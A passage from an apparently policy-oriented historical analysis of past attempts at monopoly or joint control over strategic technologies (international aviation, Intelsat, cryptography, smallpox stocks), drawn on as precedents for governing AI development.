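The historian Zaidi, who with Dafoe studied the atomic negotiations, covers the wider history of such schemes in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*. British supporters of the League of Nations first proposed international control of aviation in the 1920s. They believed that aircraft could bring the world together through trade and travel, and that experts working for an international body could be trusted to run them. Zaidi calls part of this outlook "liberal militarism" because its supporters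 welcomed the bomber as an instrument of peace, so long as the right people controlled it. He argues that the same ideas later shaped the plans for atomic energy.

Zaidi sees internationalism as intertwined with nationalism and imperialism, not simply opposed to them. In his account, the proposals reflected their supporters' political aims, the balance of power, and the state of each country's aircraft industry. Supporters of an international air force in the 1930s meant it to defend liberal states against countries that wanted to overturn the existing order.

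The Geneva documents fit well with the argument that the plans served national interests. France gained most from the borders drawn in 1919, and under Tardieu's plan an international force would have defended them. The rule for sharing out aircraft orders favoured countries that already had large factories. Britain's exception for police bombing protected its hold on the empire. But a plan can serve national interests without being a fraud or a bad idea. Governments rarely sign treaties that don't benefit them, and an arrangement that protected France from German airliners might have protected Belgium and Poland too.

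### Chicago, 1944

The idea returned during the Second World War, when governments had to decide who would fly where after the war. In late 1944 fifty-two countries sent delegates to a conference in Chicago. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international authority own and operate airlines on the main world routes, while each country kept its domestic services. Both countries were remote, depended on long air routes and could not hope to compete with American airlines.

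The United States had by far the most transport aircraft and wanted its airlines to compete freely. Britain had concentrated on building combat aircraft during the war, and it wanted an authority that would share out routes and flights without owning the airlines. The conference rejected common ownership, and the Americans and British did not fully settle their disagreement.

The delegates did agree on the Chicago Convention, the treaty that still governs international flying. Its first article, in the official American text of the *Convention between the United States of America and other governments* (1944), recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". Foreign airlines therefore need a government's permission to run scheduled services to its airports, and governments have mostly exchanged these permissions through agreements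 between two countries. In *International Economic Regulation of Air Transport I*, the legal scholar Thomas found no uniform international rules on how many companies could fly the world's routes.

The conference also created a regulatory body. An interim agreement, printed in *International Civil Aviation* (1944), set up a provisional organisation in which sovereign states would cooperate on technical matters and receive advice. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *International Civil Aviation*, the provisional body existed from August 1945 to April 1947, when the permanent International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) replaced it. ICAO sets common standards for areas such as navigation and pilots' licences, but governments and companies own the aircraft.

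New Zealand kept pressing for international ownership. The New Zealand Delegation (1946) reported to its parliament on the provisional organisation's first assembly, held in Montreal in May 1946. The delegation's chairman, David Wilson, was pleased that the assembly had recognised the proposals for international ownership and would study them further. The delegation called this "marked progress", but it never led to international ownership.

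By 1944 the original security argument had lost much of its force, because airliners could no longer match purpose-built bombers. The remaining argument was mostly about trade, and the leading country had the most to lose from sharing. The Americans expected airliners to be profitable and did not think a foreign airline could destroy New York. This may explain why the United States refused to pool its airliners barely eighteen months before it offered to hand over its atomic plants.

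### The Wright patents

The American government had already dealt with a private monopoly in aviation. In 1906 Orville and Wilbur Wright received a patent on their method of keeping an aeroplane level by twisting the wings to change the lift on each side. They claimed that it also covered the hinged flaps that their rival Glenn Curtiss used for the same purpose. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, and a federal appeals court upheld their claim in 1914. Any practical aeroplane needed some such method of control, so the patent's owner could legally block other American manufacturers.

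The government lost patience when it needed aircraft for the First World War. In March 1917 Congress voted $1 million to buy the basic aircraft patents or take them compulsorily. Under this pressure, manufacturers agreed in July to pool their patents through a new Manufacturers Aircraft Association. Any member could use the others' inventions for a fee of $200 per aircraft. The company that now held the Wright patent received $135 of each fee and Curtiss's company $40, until each had collected $2 million or its patents had expired.

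The pool ended the owners' power to exclude competitors but still paid them for their inventions. Historians disagree about how much the dispute had slowed American production, since Curtiss kept building aircraft throughout the lawsuits. The American patent also did not apply to factories in Europe, where the war had pushed manufacturers far ahead. Most American pilots at the front in France flew French and British aircraft.

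## How did Intelsat keep its near-monopoly on international satellites, and why did it lose it?

Twenty years after the Chicago conference rejected an international airline, a group of mostly Western countries agreed to own communications satellites jointly. Their consortium, Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium), began in August 1964 and had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The United States was far ahead in satellites, as it had been in airliners, but this time it proposed joint ownership itself.

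A communications satellite relays radio signals between ground stations, which can be on different continents. Before satellites, telephone calls between continents had to travel by undersea cable or shortwave radio, and live television couldn't cross an ocean.

### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It launched its first communications satellite in 1958, and no European country had one until 1974. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests building AGI through a similar consortium, says the American government committed to an international system before consulting any other country or thinking much about how it would work.

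The United States wanted a global satellite network partly for prestige. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first man in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite network, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. The network seemed likely to bring a quicker victory than the moon landing, because American engineers already led in communications satellites.

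American officials also wanted to reach poorer countries, many of them newly independent, before the Soviet Union did. They hoped that satellites would spread American culture and draw these countries away from communism and from their former colonial rulers. A network imposed by Washington would have been less persuasive. The network also needed foreign consent, because other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Grosselin, writing in the Space Force Journal, argues that three American administrations put cooperation with other countries above short-term profit. The government was still trying to reach poorer countries in March 1966, when the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 342* (1966) dealt with American help in bringing satellite service to less-developed nations early.

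The government also worried about AT&T, which ran most American telephone services and handled nearly all international calls from the United States. In the summer of 1960 AT&T told the federal regulator that it planned its own global satellite system. Its satellites would fly at medium altitude and move across the sky, so the system would need many of them, along with expensive ground stations to track them. A satellite in "geostationary" orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. It can use simpler ground stations, which suited poorer countries and American troops abroad. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries, since most traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

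AT&T's type of satellite was more developed, and Forethought thinks AT&T's network would probably have been the fastest way to connect the rich countries. The government accepted some delay to get a system with a wider reach.

### COMSAT and the agreements of 1964

US government departments disagreed about who should own the country's part of the system. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected new legislation to take too long. The State Department thought public ownership would look better abroad, and the Justice Department worried about a private monopoly.

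Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962. The Act provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a public task, which COMSAT (1978) later described as establishing a global commercial system "as expeditiously as practicable" with organisations in other countries.

COMSAT raised $200 million in 1964 by selling half its shares to telecommunications companies and half to the public. AT&T held 29 percent, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says gave it a strong voice but fell well short of control. The telecommunications companies elected six of the fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the U.S. president appointed three.

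The Americans kept the international negotiations small. They avoided the United Nations, where they feared Soviet delay and expected poorer countries to demand one vote each. West European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to balance the Europeans.

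Negotiators finished two linked agreements in time to be signed in Washington on 20 August 1964. The founding list had nineteen countries, and Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists eleven for which the arrangement took effect immediately. The agreements were explicitly interim. European governments wanted a promise of new terms later because they expected to have better technology by then, and therefore a stronger position. The Americans agreed in return for control during the early years, when Intelsat would choose its satellites.

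Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. It could carry 240 telephone calls at once or one television channel. The 1964 agreements had aimed for basic global coverage by late 1967, but COMSAT dates full coverage to 1969, just in time to broadcast the moon landing. That was about two years late, though only seven years after the Act. The satellites Intelsat began launching in 1971 could each carry at least 5,000 calls.

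### How the votes worked

The Interim Communications Satellite Committee governed Intelsat, and COMSAT managed the system under the committee's direction. Each member's share of the votes equalled its share of the costs, which negotiators based on estimates of international telephone traffic. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 km, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share.

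The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the starting shares, including 61.0 percent for the United States. The founders' shares would shrink in proportion as other countries joined, but the newcomers' original shares could not total more than 17 percent. The founders would therefore keep at least 83 percent, and new members could not reduce the American share below about 50.6 percent (61.0 × 0.83).

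| Members | Starting share of votes (%) | Share if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

(Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 percent and its minimum as 50.5, but the 17 percent cut would reduce 60.1 to 49.9.)

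The Committee had to try to agree unanimously, and according to Forethought it usually did. When it didn't, ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone. But the United States couldn't hold a meeting alone, because the members present had to have at least 8.5 more votes than the largest member had.

Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, the charges to users and large contracts. The members in favour had to have at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, the United States. It had 61 votes at the start, so each of these decisions needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could pass none of these decisions without the United States.

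But the Americans also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at least four more had to come from Europe. Either France or West Germany could supply those on its own. European governments could therefore block an American proposal only if they stayed almost completely united.

Another rule stopped the European members from blocking the first global network indefinitely. If the Committee failed for sixty days to choose the network's satellites, or to approve a budget, contract or launch the network needed, the number of votes the United States needed from other members fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so with their support the United States could overrule all of Europe.

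These sums would gradually change as countries joined. If new members took up their full 17 percent, Canada, Australia and Japan would have only about 7.1 votes left between them, too few to supply the smaller margin. The new members could then supply even the larger margin, so the United States could pass anything with their support. But individually, most poor countries had very little say. A seat on the Committee required 1.5 percent, so a country with 0.05 percent, the Vatican's starting share, would have needed 29 partners of the same size to get one.

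### What members got for their money

Members jointly owned the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, for which they were to pay an estimated $200 million in total. Each country could own its ground stations, subject to the Committee's approval. Users paid charges that covered Intelsat's costs and a return on its capital, and members received this return in proportion to their investment. Intelsat worked much like a cooperative, because its main customers were also its owners.

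Members could use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only in equipment for Intelsat's own system. The agreements also excluded anything to do with rockets. A European company could therefore learn to build better satellites for Intelsat, but it got no right to use those inventions in a competing satellite and no help launching one.

Intelsat's rules on contracts also favoured the United States. Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price, and spread the work among its members only when bids were comparable. American companies had started earlier and could draw on NASA's research, so they won most of the work. By about 1972 the United States was providing 52 percent of Intelsat's capital and receiving 92 percent of its spending, Sebesta reports in a chapter of Butrica's *Beyond the Ionosphere* (1997), a NASA history of satellite communications.

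### Control over rockets

The 1964 agreements state the aim of "a single global commercial communications satellite system", but no article forbids members from building another. Forethought says that the agreements disallowed regional systems, but if they did, it was only by implication. The practical obstacle was much stronger, because in the 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union had rockets that could put a communications satellite into a high orbit.

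President Johnson made it policy to use this chokepoint in September 1965, with the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965). Under the version he approved in 1967, the government could refuse important technology to any country that would use it against the single global system. The policy covered satellites and rockets, their parts, detailed drawings, production methods and launches, but not ground stations or ordinary scientific publications. Officials could judge a buyer's intentions regardless of what the buyer told them, and could enforce the policy by denying export licences.

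France and West Germany tested the policy with Symphonie, a pair of satellites they built together. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, each could carry two television channels or several hundred telephone channels, and one of the two governments' main motives was to strengthen the European aerospace industry. In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch the satellites. NASA agreed on condition that they were experimental, which the directors took to mean that it would not launch anything that would compete with Intelsat.

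Symphonie's directors chose a planned European rocket instead, but it failed in a test in November 1971 and its backers cancelled it in 1973. The directors had to go back to NASA, which launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says that the launch contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. European governments had designed and paid for a possible competitor to Intelsat, but the United States kept it out of the market by controlling the launch.

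Washington had no such control over the Soviet Union, which proposed its own consortium, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in the early 1970s. Its founding treaty stressed respect for the sovereignty and independence of states, which would appeal to anyone who disliked American voting power. But Intersputnik stayed small. Soviet long-distance communications were mostly domestic, so the government had less reason to build an international system.

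Soviet technology also lagged. Pelton (2025), a former Intelsat official, compares the early Soviet satellites he saw in a museum near Moscow to clunky "washing machines". He is not a neutral judge, but Forethought also reports an American lead.

American officials still worried that Intersputnik could benefit if Intelsat broke up. According to one memorandum in the National Archives, the United States could not stop the Soviet Union from offering satellites to other countries, but should not make this easier by launching regional systems outside Intelsat. Canada's request for a domestic satellite was awkward for the same reason. Another memorandum there warns that if the Americans launched a Canadian satellite wholly independent of Intelsat, they would have no good reason to refuse the Europeans. An American rocket launched Canada's satellite in 1972.

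### Military satellites stayed national

Intelsat's partners shared only the civilian service, because the United States never put its military communications under Intelsat's control. It planned to use Intelsat for general government business, but the White House memorandum provided for a separate defence satellite system for needs that a commercial service couldn't meet. The United States also encouraged selected allies to use this defence system instead of building their own.

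Communications satellites were not weapons, but they were strategically important because they could carry propaganda to distant countries and orders to distant troops. Still, a government that launched its own telephone satellite would mainly cost Intelsat some revenue, so the members could accept quite loose rules. Any member could leave on three months' notice, and the agreements did not provide for inspectors to look for rival systems. Intelsat's success is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a shared monopoly on a technology that could destroy them.

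The rockets were more dangerous than the satellites, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also be adapted to carry a nuclear warhead. The United States kept its own rockets under national control, but its officials disagreed about whether to support European ones. Sebesta describes how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to encourage European work on space, hoping it would draw resources away from nuclear missiles, while other officials wanted to hold it back to protect Intelsat.

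### The permanent agreements

The interim agreements stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the United States had no reason to hurry. The members began negotiating a new agreement in February 1969. It opened for signature in August 1971 (INTELSAT, 1971) and took effect in February 1973, three years after the original target date.

The agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. A new Assembly of Parties gave every member country one vote, although bodies with weighted voting continued to direct Intelsat's finances and daily business.

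Members could now set up separate international systems if they first consulted Intelsat about technical compatibility and possible economic harm. Intelsat's findings were not binding, but they became important because the United States made its launches depend on them.

In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the Europeans that the United States would launch their regional satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding. The Europeans took this to mean that opponents of the satellites would need a two-thirds majority. COMSAT complained in December. In January 1971 Johnson assured the company, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that supporters would need the two-thirds majority. If all 77 members voted, the Europeans would then need 52 supporters instead of 26.

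Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that they could reach that number if the United States objected. The Americans had given up their formal veto over Intelsat's major decisions, but they kept something close to a veto over European satellites as long as Europe depended on American rockets. The White House's later *Space Assistance and Cooperation Policy* still required launches for foreign customers to be consistent with obligations under agreements such as Intelsat.

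### Competitors, cables and the end of the Cold War

In July 1973 European governments agreed to build a new rocket, Ariane. France had pressed for it so that Europe would be independent of the United States, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Sebesta writes that scholars generally think American launch policy influenced the decision, though it was only one of several reasons. French leaders already wanted more independence in defence and industry, so they might have built Ariane even if NASA had offered launches without conditions.

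Once Ariane was available, the United States could no longer block competitors by refusing to launch their satellites. The rocket first flew in 1979, and a company began selling commercial launches on it in 1980. The Office of Technology Assessment's *International Cooperation and Competition in Civilian Space Activities* (1985), a report to the U.S. Congress, noted that countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union could now put satellites into orbit. Western Europe's regional network, Eutelsat, started operating in 1982, and an Ariane rocket launched its first satellite the following year.

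Intelsat had also been losing traffic to domestic satellites since the 1970s, including American ones from 1974. A more serious change came in 1983, when American companies applied to compete with Intelsat on international routes. President Reagan allowed competition the next year, so the United States was now licensing rivals to the single global system it had once used its rockets to protect.

Intelsat's control over satellites did not extend to cables. In 1988 telephone companies opened the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which sent signals as pulses of light through glass. Fibre could carry a lot of traffic between two fixed points, and it avoided the delay of about a quarter of a second while a signal travelled up to a geostationary satellite and back. During the 1990s Intelsat lost most of its traditional business of carrying telephone calls between two places, and it turned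 to other services, especially in regions without cables. Fibre would have taken much of the telephone traffic even if Europe had never built a rocket and Reagan had refused every application.

Competition also weakened the rich members' support for the consortium. When Intelsat cut prices on busy routes to compete with rivals, its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them for poorer countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The American government had once valued cheap service to those countries as a way of winning influence, but this mattered much less after the Cold War.

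In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies, a new Dutch company that was to compete with it. Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001. The American law behind the original system, the 1962 Act, outlasted the consortium. Several of the president's duties under it, including supervising COMSAT's foreign relationships, did not lapse until April 2005, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces American statutes.

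## Can a monopoly last when the dangerous thing can be copied?

The United States protected Intelsat by refusing to launch other people's satellites. A government can't control an idea that way, because two people can have the same idea separately. A living organism is also hard to control, because a tiny sample can grow into a large one. Governments have tried to control both ideas, in the case of cryptography, and organisms, in the case of the smallpox virus.

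### A near-monopoly on codes

Cryptography is the science of making messages unreadable to anyone except the intended recipient. After the Second World War, the National Security Agency (NSA) dominated it in the United States and GCHQ dominated it in Britain. Both agencies protect their own government's messages and try to read those of other governments. Strong codes make foreign messages harder to read, but the same codes can protect a bank or a hospital.

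The NSA had a near-monopoly on American cryptography from the early 1950s until about 1970. It hired the experts and kept their work secret, and it had few competitors because there was hardly any private market. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, recalled that at first the only buyers of encryption apart from governments were drug dealers (Corrigan-Gibbs, Stanford Magazine, 2014).

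### The same discovery, made twice

At that time, two people who wanted to write to each other in code first had to share a secret key. Armies had to produce and deliver huge numbers of keys. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone at GCHQ, including himself, assumed that sharing a key was unavoidable, so nobody looked for an alternative.

James Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. It proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the callers would not need to share a secret beforehand. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could, in principle, be protected in a similar way.

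His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With the small primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18, the remainder when 2<sup>35</sup> is divided by 35. Anyone who knows the two primes can work back to the message. Anyone else has to find the primes from N, which is easy for 35 but extremely slow when each prime has a hundred digits or more. The method became known as public-key cryptography because N can be public.

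Academics with no access to this secret work soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked at Stanford University, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The references in Ellis's account give these dates:

| Idea | Secret report at GCHQ | Public paper | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Nearly 6½ years |
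| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 3 months |

The last interval understates GCHQ's lead, because Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it up. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie has accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

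The two main ideas stayed secret for between three and six and a half years, and the secrecy ended without a leak. We can infer little from these intervals about how long secrets usually last, because few outsiders had worked on the problem before computers created a commercial need for codes. We also know only about the secrets that somebody rediscovered or an agency chose to release.

GCHQ gained surprisingly little from being first to discover public-key methods. The agencies knew of them before anyone else but were not the first to build equipment that used them. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, says that the high cost of computing held back early development. According to Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the first military device to use public-key methods was an American secure telephone of the 1980s, built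 long after the academics had published.

### Trying to control research

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing such work might break arms export law. Hellman's group was due to speak soon at the institute's symposium at Cornell University. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but Hellman remembered him adding that if a court found Hellman guilty, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman gave his students' talks himself to protect them, and the government took no action. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

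By the time of the symposium it was too late to keep the method secret. Scientific American had described it in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

Inman then looked for better forms of control. NSA lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive publications for up to five years, but Congress showed no interest. NSA officials also tried comparing cryptography with nuclear weapons research, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts. This had little effect because the public didn't see codes as comparably dangerous.

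Patent law allowed the government to impose secrecy. In 1978 the Patent Office told George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, that he could face two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his encryption device. The government withdrew the secrecy order that June after protests.

Funding looked more promising, since the government paid for most serious academic work on cryptography. The NSA reviewed some applications to the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, but the NSA approved the one from Rivest that helped pay for the MIT method. Corrigan-Gibbs quotes an internal NSA history, according to which the proposal was so general that "the Agency did not spot the threat". Reviewers could hardly have done better, because they had to judge the proposal before anyone had made the discovery.

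The NSA and the universities eventually agreed on voluntary review. Authors could send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the NSA could ask for changes. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. NSA officials still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Wallerstein doubted the system would suit other sciences, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Inman said the system lasted about a decade and then collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

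### Controlling products

The government had more control over products than over papers. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards adopted an official code for commercial use, the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed. The NSA had wanted IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 as much work as trying every 64-bit key. Inman later explained that the NSA wanted a code that would protect companies from their competitors, but not from a country with a serious code-breaking effort.

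Export controls extended this policy abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that they had two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong cryptography, which senior intelligence officials accepted they couldn't prevent forever. The second was to let the government watch and influence what companies were developing, because exporters had to show it their products. Until 1983 every export needed its own State Department licence. A 1992 agreement let companies export mass-market software more easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits.

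In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise for telephones. The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen in. Using the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone wanted it. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a telephone that American officials could unlock. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while defeating the part that gave the government access. The administration abandoned the chip within a few years, though it kept promoting "key recovery", a similar idea in which a third party can recover the key.

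Encryption software was crossing borders anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. By March 1994, companies had developed and distributed about 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries.

The government retreated in stages:

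- **November 1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the looser controls of the Commerce Department. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop it.
- **1998:** The administration relaxed the rules on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger ones for buyers such as insurance companies and foreign subsidiaries of American firms.
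- **January 2000:** Companies could export products with keys of any length to most private users abroad after a technical review.

The White House (1996) announced the first change by citing the growing legitimate use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. The Commerce Department still thought the remaining controls could be "very effective", because few countries could make advanced encryption products and most of those shared American interests. That argument applied better to companies than to free software.

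The controls did not noticeably delay the discovery or publication of public-key cryptography. They probably did delay strong encryption in American products sold abroad, which were still limited to 40-bit keys in the mid-1990s. Nobody can say by how much, because demand was also low. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that this was why foreign governments and others adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared.

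Inman also changed his mind about what the government should have wanted. After thieves stole parts of the designs for the American F-35 fighter, he said that, given the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could provide codes to protect private companies' secrets. The government gave up its controls partly because strong codes had become useful to nearly everyone. It would have had less reason to give them up if the spread of strong codes had been mainly harmful.

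### Smallpox in two laboratories

Unlike a code, smallpox has no everyday use that would lead businesses to demand access. Doctors recorded the last naturally occurring case in Somalia in 1977. In the summer of 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease, and she died that September. She worked in the same building as a smallpox research laboratory. Investigators traced the virus to the laboratory but never settled how it had reached her.

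Janet Parker was the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her death strengthened the case for keeping the virus in as few places as possible. Dozens of laboratories had been holding samples, and the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded them to destroy their stocks or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories officially held the virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

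This is a shared monopoly in which WHO owns neither laboratory. Under the rules described in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), scientists may work with live virus only in the high-security laboratories at the two sites, and only with WHO's permission. The rules also bar any other laboratory from holding more than a fifth of the virus's DNA, and bar anyone from trying to make live virus from DNA. WHO sends inspectors to each site every two years. According to WHO, the inspectors who visited Atlanta in the spring of 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction.

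The official count has been wrong at least once. In June 2014 staff at an American facility found 16 decades-old vials that were labelled smallpox or might have contained it. Six contained virus that could still grow. WHO had the contents tested and destroyed in front of witnesses, and nobody was hurt. But the episode shows why a virus is harder to account for than uranium. A bomb needs kilograms of uranium, so inspectors can tolerate small measurement errors, whereas one forgotten vial of virus could be enough to grow a new stock.

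### Whether to destroy the virus

WHO first planned to destroy the two remaining stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but postponed this under pressure from the United States and other rich countries. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, has returned to the question ever since. Its *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the virus because research was unfinished. In 2011 the assembly repeated that the stocks should be destroyed but set no date. The subject was still on its list of progress reports in 2025.

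The United States and Russia wanted to keep the smallpox virus to develop better vaccines and drugs in case the disease returned. Critics replied that this research was nearly complete. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, a joint statement by campaign groups, complained that the number of approved projects was rising when it should have been falling towards zero.

When WHO's scientific advisers met in 2018, most thought that new vaccines required no work with live smallpox virus beyond the studies already approved. They disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it, but most thought that drug research still did. American regulators had approved the first smallpox drug that July, and the advisers wanted a second that worked differently.

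Each new goal therefore gave the two governments a reason to keep the virus a little longer. Some of these reasons were good, since a drug could save many lives in an outbreak. WHO also had no power to make either government destroy its stock.

### The horsepox experiment

In March 2017 an American company, Tonix, announced that the Canadian scientist David Evans, of the University of Alberta, had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, no longer circulates and isn't a threat to people. Evans was working on a safer smallpox vaccine, and his team reportedly spent about $100,000.

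After the synthesis of horsepox, many biologists concluded that smallpox could be synthesized too. "If it's possible with horsepox, it's possible with smallpox," said the virologist Gerd Sutter, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020). *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) argues that the experiment brought the return of smallpox one step closer. A WHO advisory group on synthetic biology had already concluded in 2015 that the risk was rising.

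The experiment weakened both sides of the old debate over whether to destroy the virus stocks. Supporters of destruction could no longer promise that it would end the danger, even if no forgotten vials remained. Opponents could say that doctors now needed better drugs, but they also had to explain why they needed the original stocks if scientists could recreate the virus in an emergency. Guarding the two laboratories still makes theft harder, but theft is no longer the only way to get the virus.

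Governments therefore also need defences that work wherever an outbreak comes from. WHO estimated in 2019 that countries held 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. WHO itself kept 2.8 million doses in Switzerland, and four countries had promised it another 27 million.

### Objects, knowledge and skill

A monopoly can depend on controlling three different things:

- **Objects**, such as uranium, centrifuges or vials of virus. Officials can count, guard and destroy them. The theft of an object usually leaves a gap, although someone who steals a little virus can grow more.
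- **Knowledge**, such as a design, a method or a genetic sequence. Its owner can keep it secret, but can't recall it after publication or stop a stranger from discovering it independently.
- **Skill**, the ability to make the knowledge work. Much of it is tacit, which means that people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. It spreads mostly when people move or train others.

Supporters of a monopoly can reasonably reply that controlling the material can still help after the knowledge has spread. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, concluded that making such viruses would remain technically hard even after Evans published his work. They thought this difficulty would limit misuse by some kinds of people. On this view, the two smallpox stocks are still worth guarding because a thief who stole a vial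 could avoid having to make the virus.

The nuclear cases support this reply up to a point. Britain had wartime experience and the Soviet Union had stolen designs, yet each still needed several years to test a bomb, though both succeeded. Lack of skill seems to hinder an individual or a small group more than a government that can hire specialists and pay for repeated failures. A government can also hire someone who has already learned the work abroad, as Pakistan did with Khan.

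The delay also shrinks when someone builds the skill into a product. Rivest and his colleagues needed advanced mathematics to invent their method, but people who downloaded PGP didn't need to understand any of it. They did still need some skill to use it safely. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people often choose bad keys or make other mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. Stealing an AI model's weights would shorten the delay even more, because the thief would have the product of the developers' skill without having to learn that skill.

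## How much can a few historical cases prove?

Arguments about a single developer rest on only seven historical cases, counting cryptography and smallpox. Two of the seven were plans that never became institutions.

| Case | What the owner controlled | Chokepoint | Lead | Could others detect a rival's work? | Offer to outsiders | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly | Plants, fissile material, weapons, secret data | Uranium ore, engineering skill | Four years | Hardly, before the first Soviet test | Very little technical help until 1954 | Four years abroad, until the Soviet bomb; 18 years over fuel at home, until Congress changed the law |
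| World atomic authority (plan) | Uranium mines, enrichment, large reactors | Uranium deposits | Three years of the American lead remained | Only with inspectors on Soviet territory | Fuel for "safe" reactors | It never began |
| Urenco and Eurodif | Commercial centrifuges; a diffusion plant | Centrifuge design and manufacture | Unclear, and shorter after Khan's theft | Only at plants that inspectors knew about | Reactor fuel; later, finished centrifuges | Urenco still operates, but its designs had leaked by the mid-1970s |
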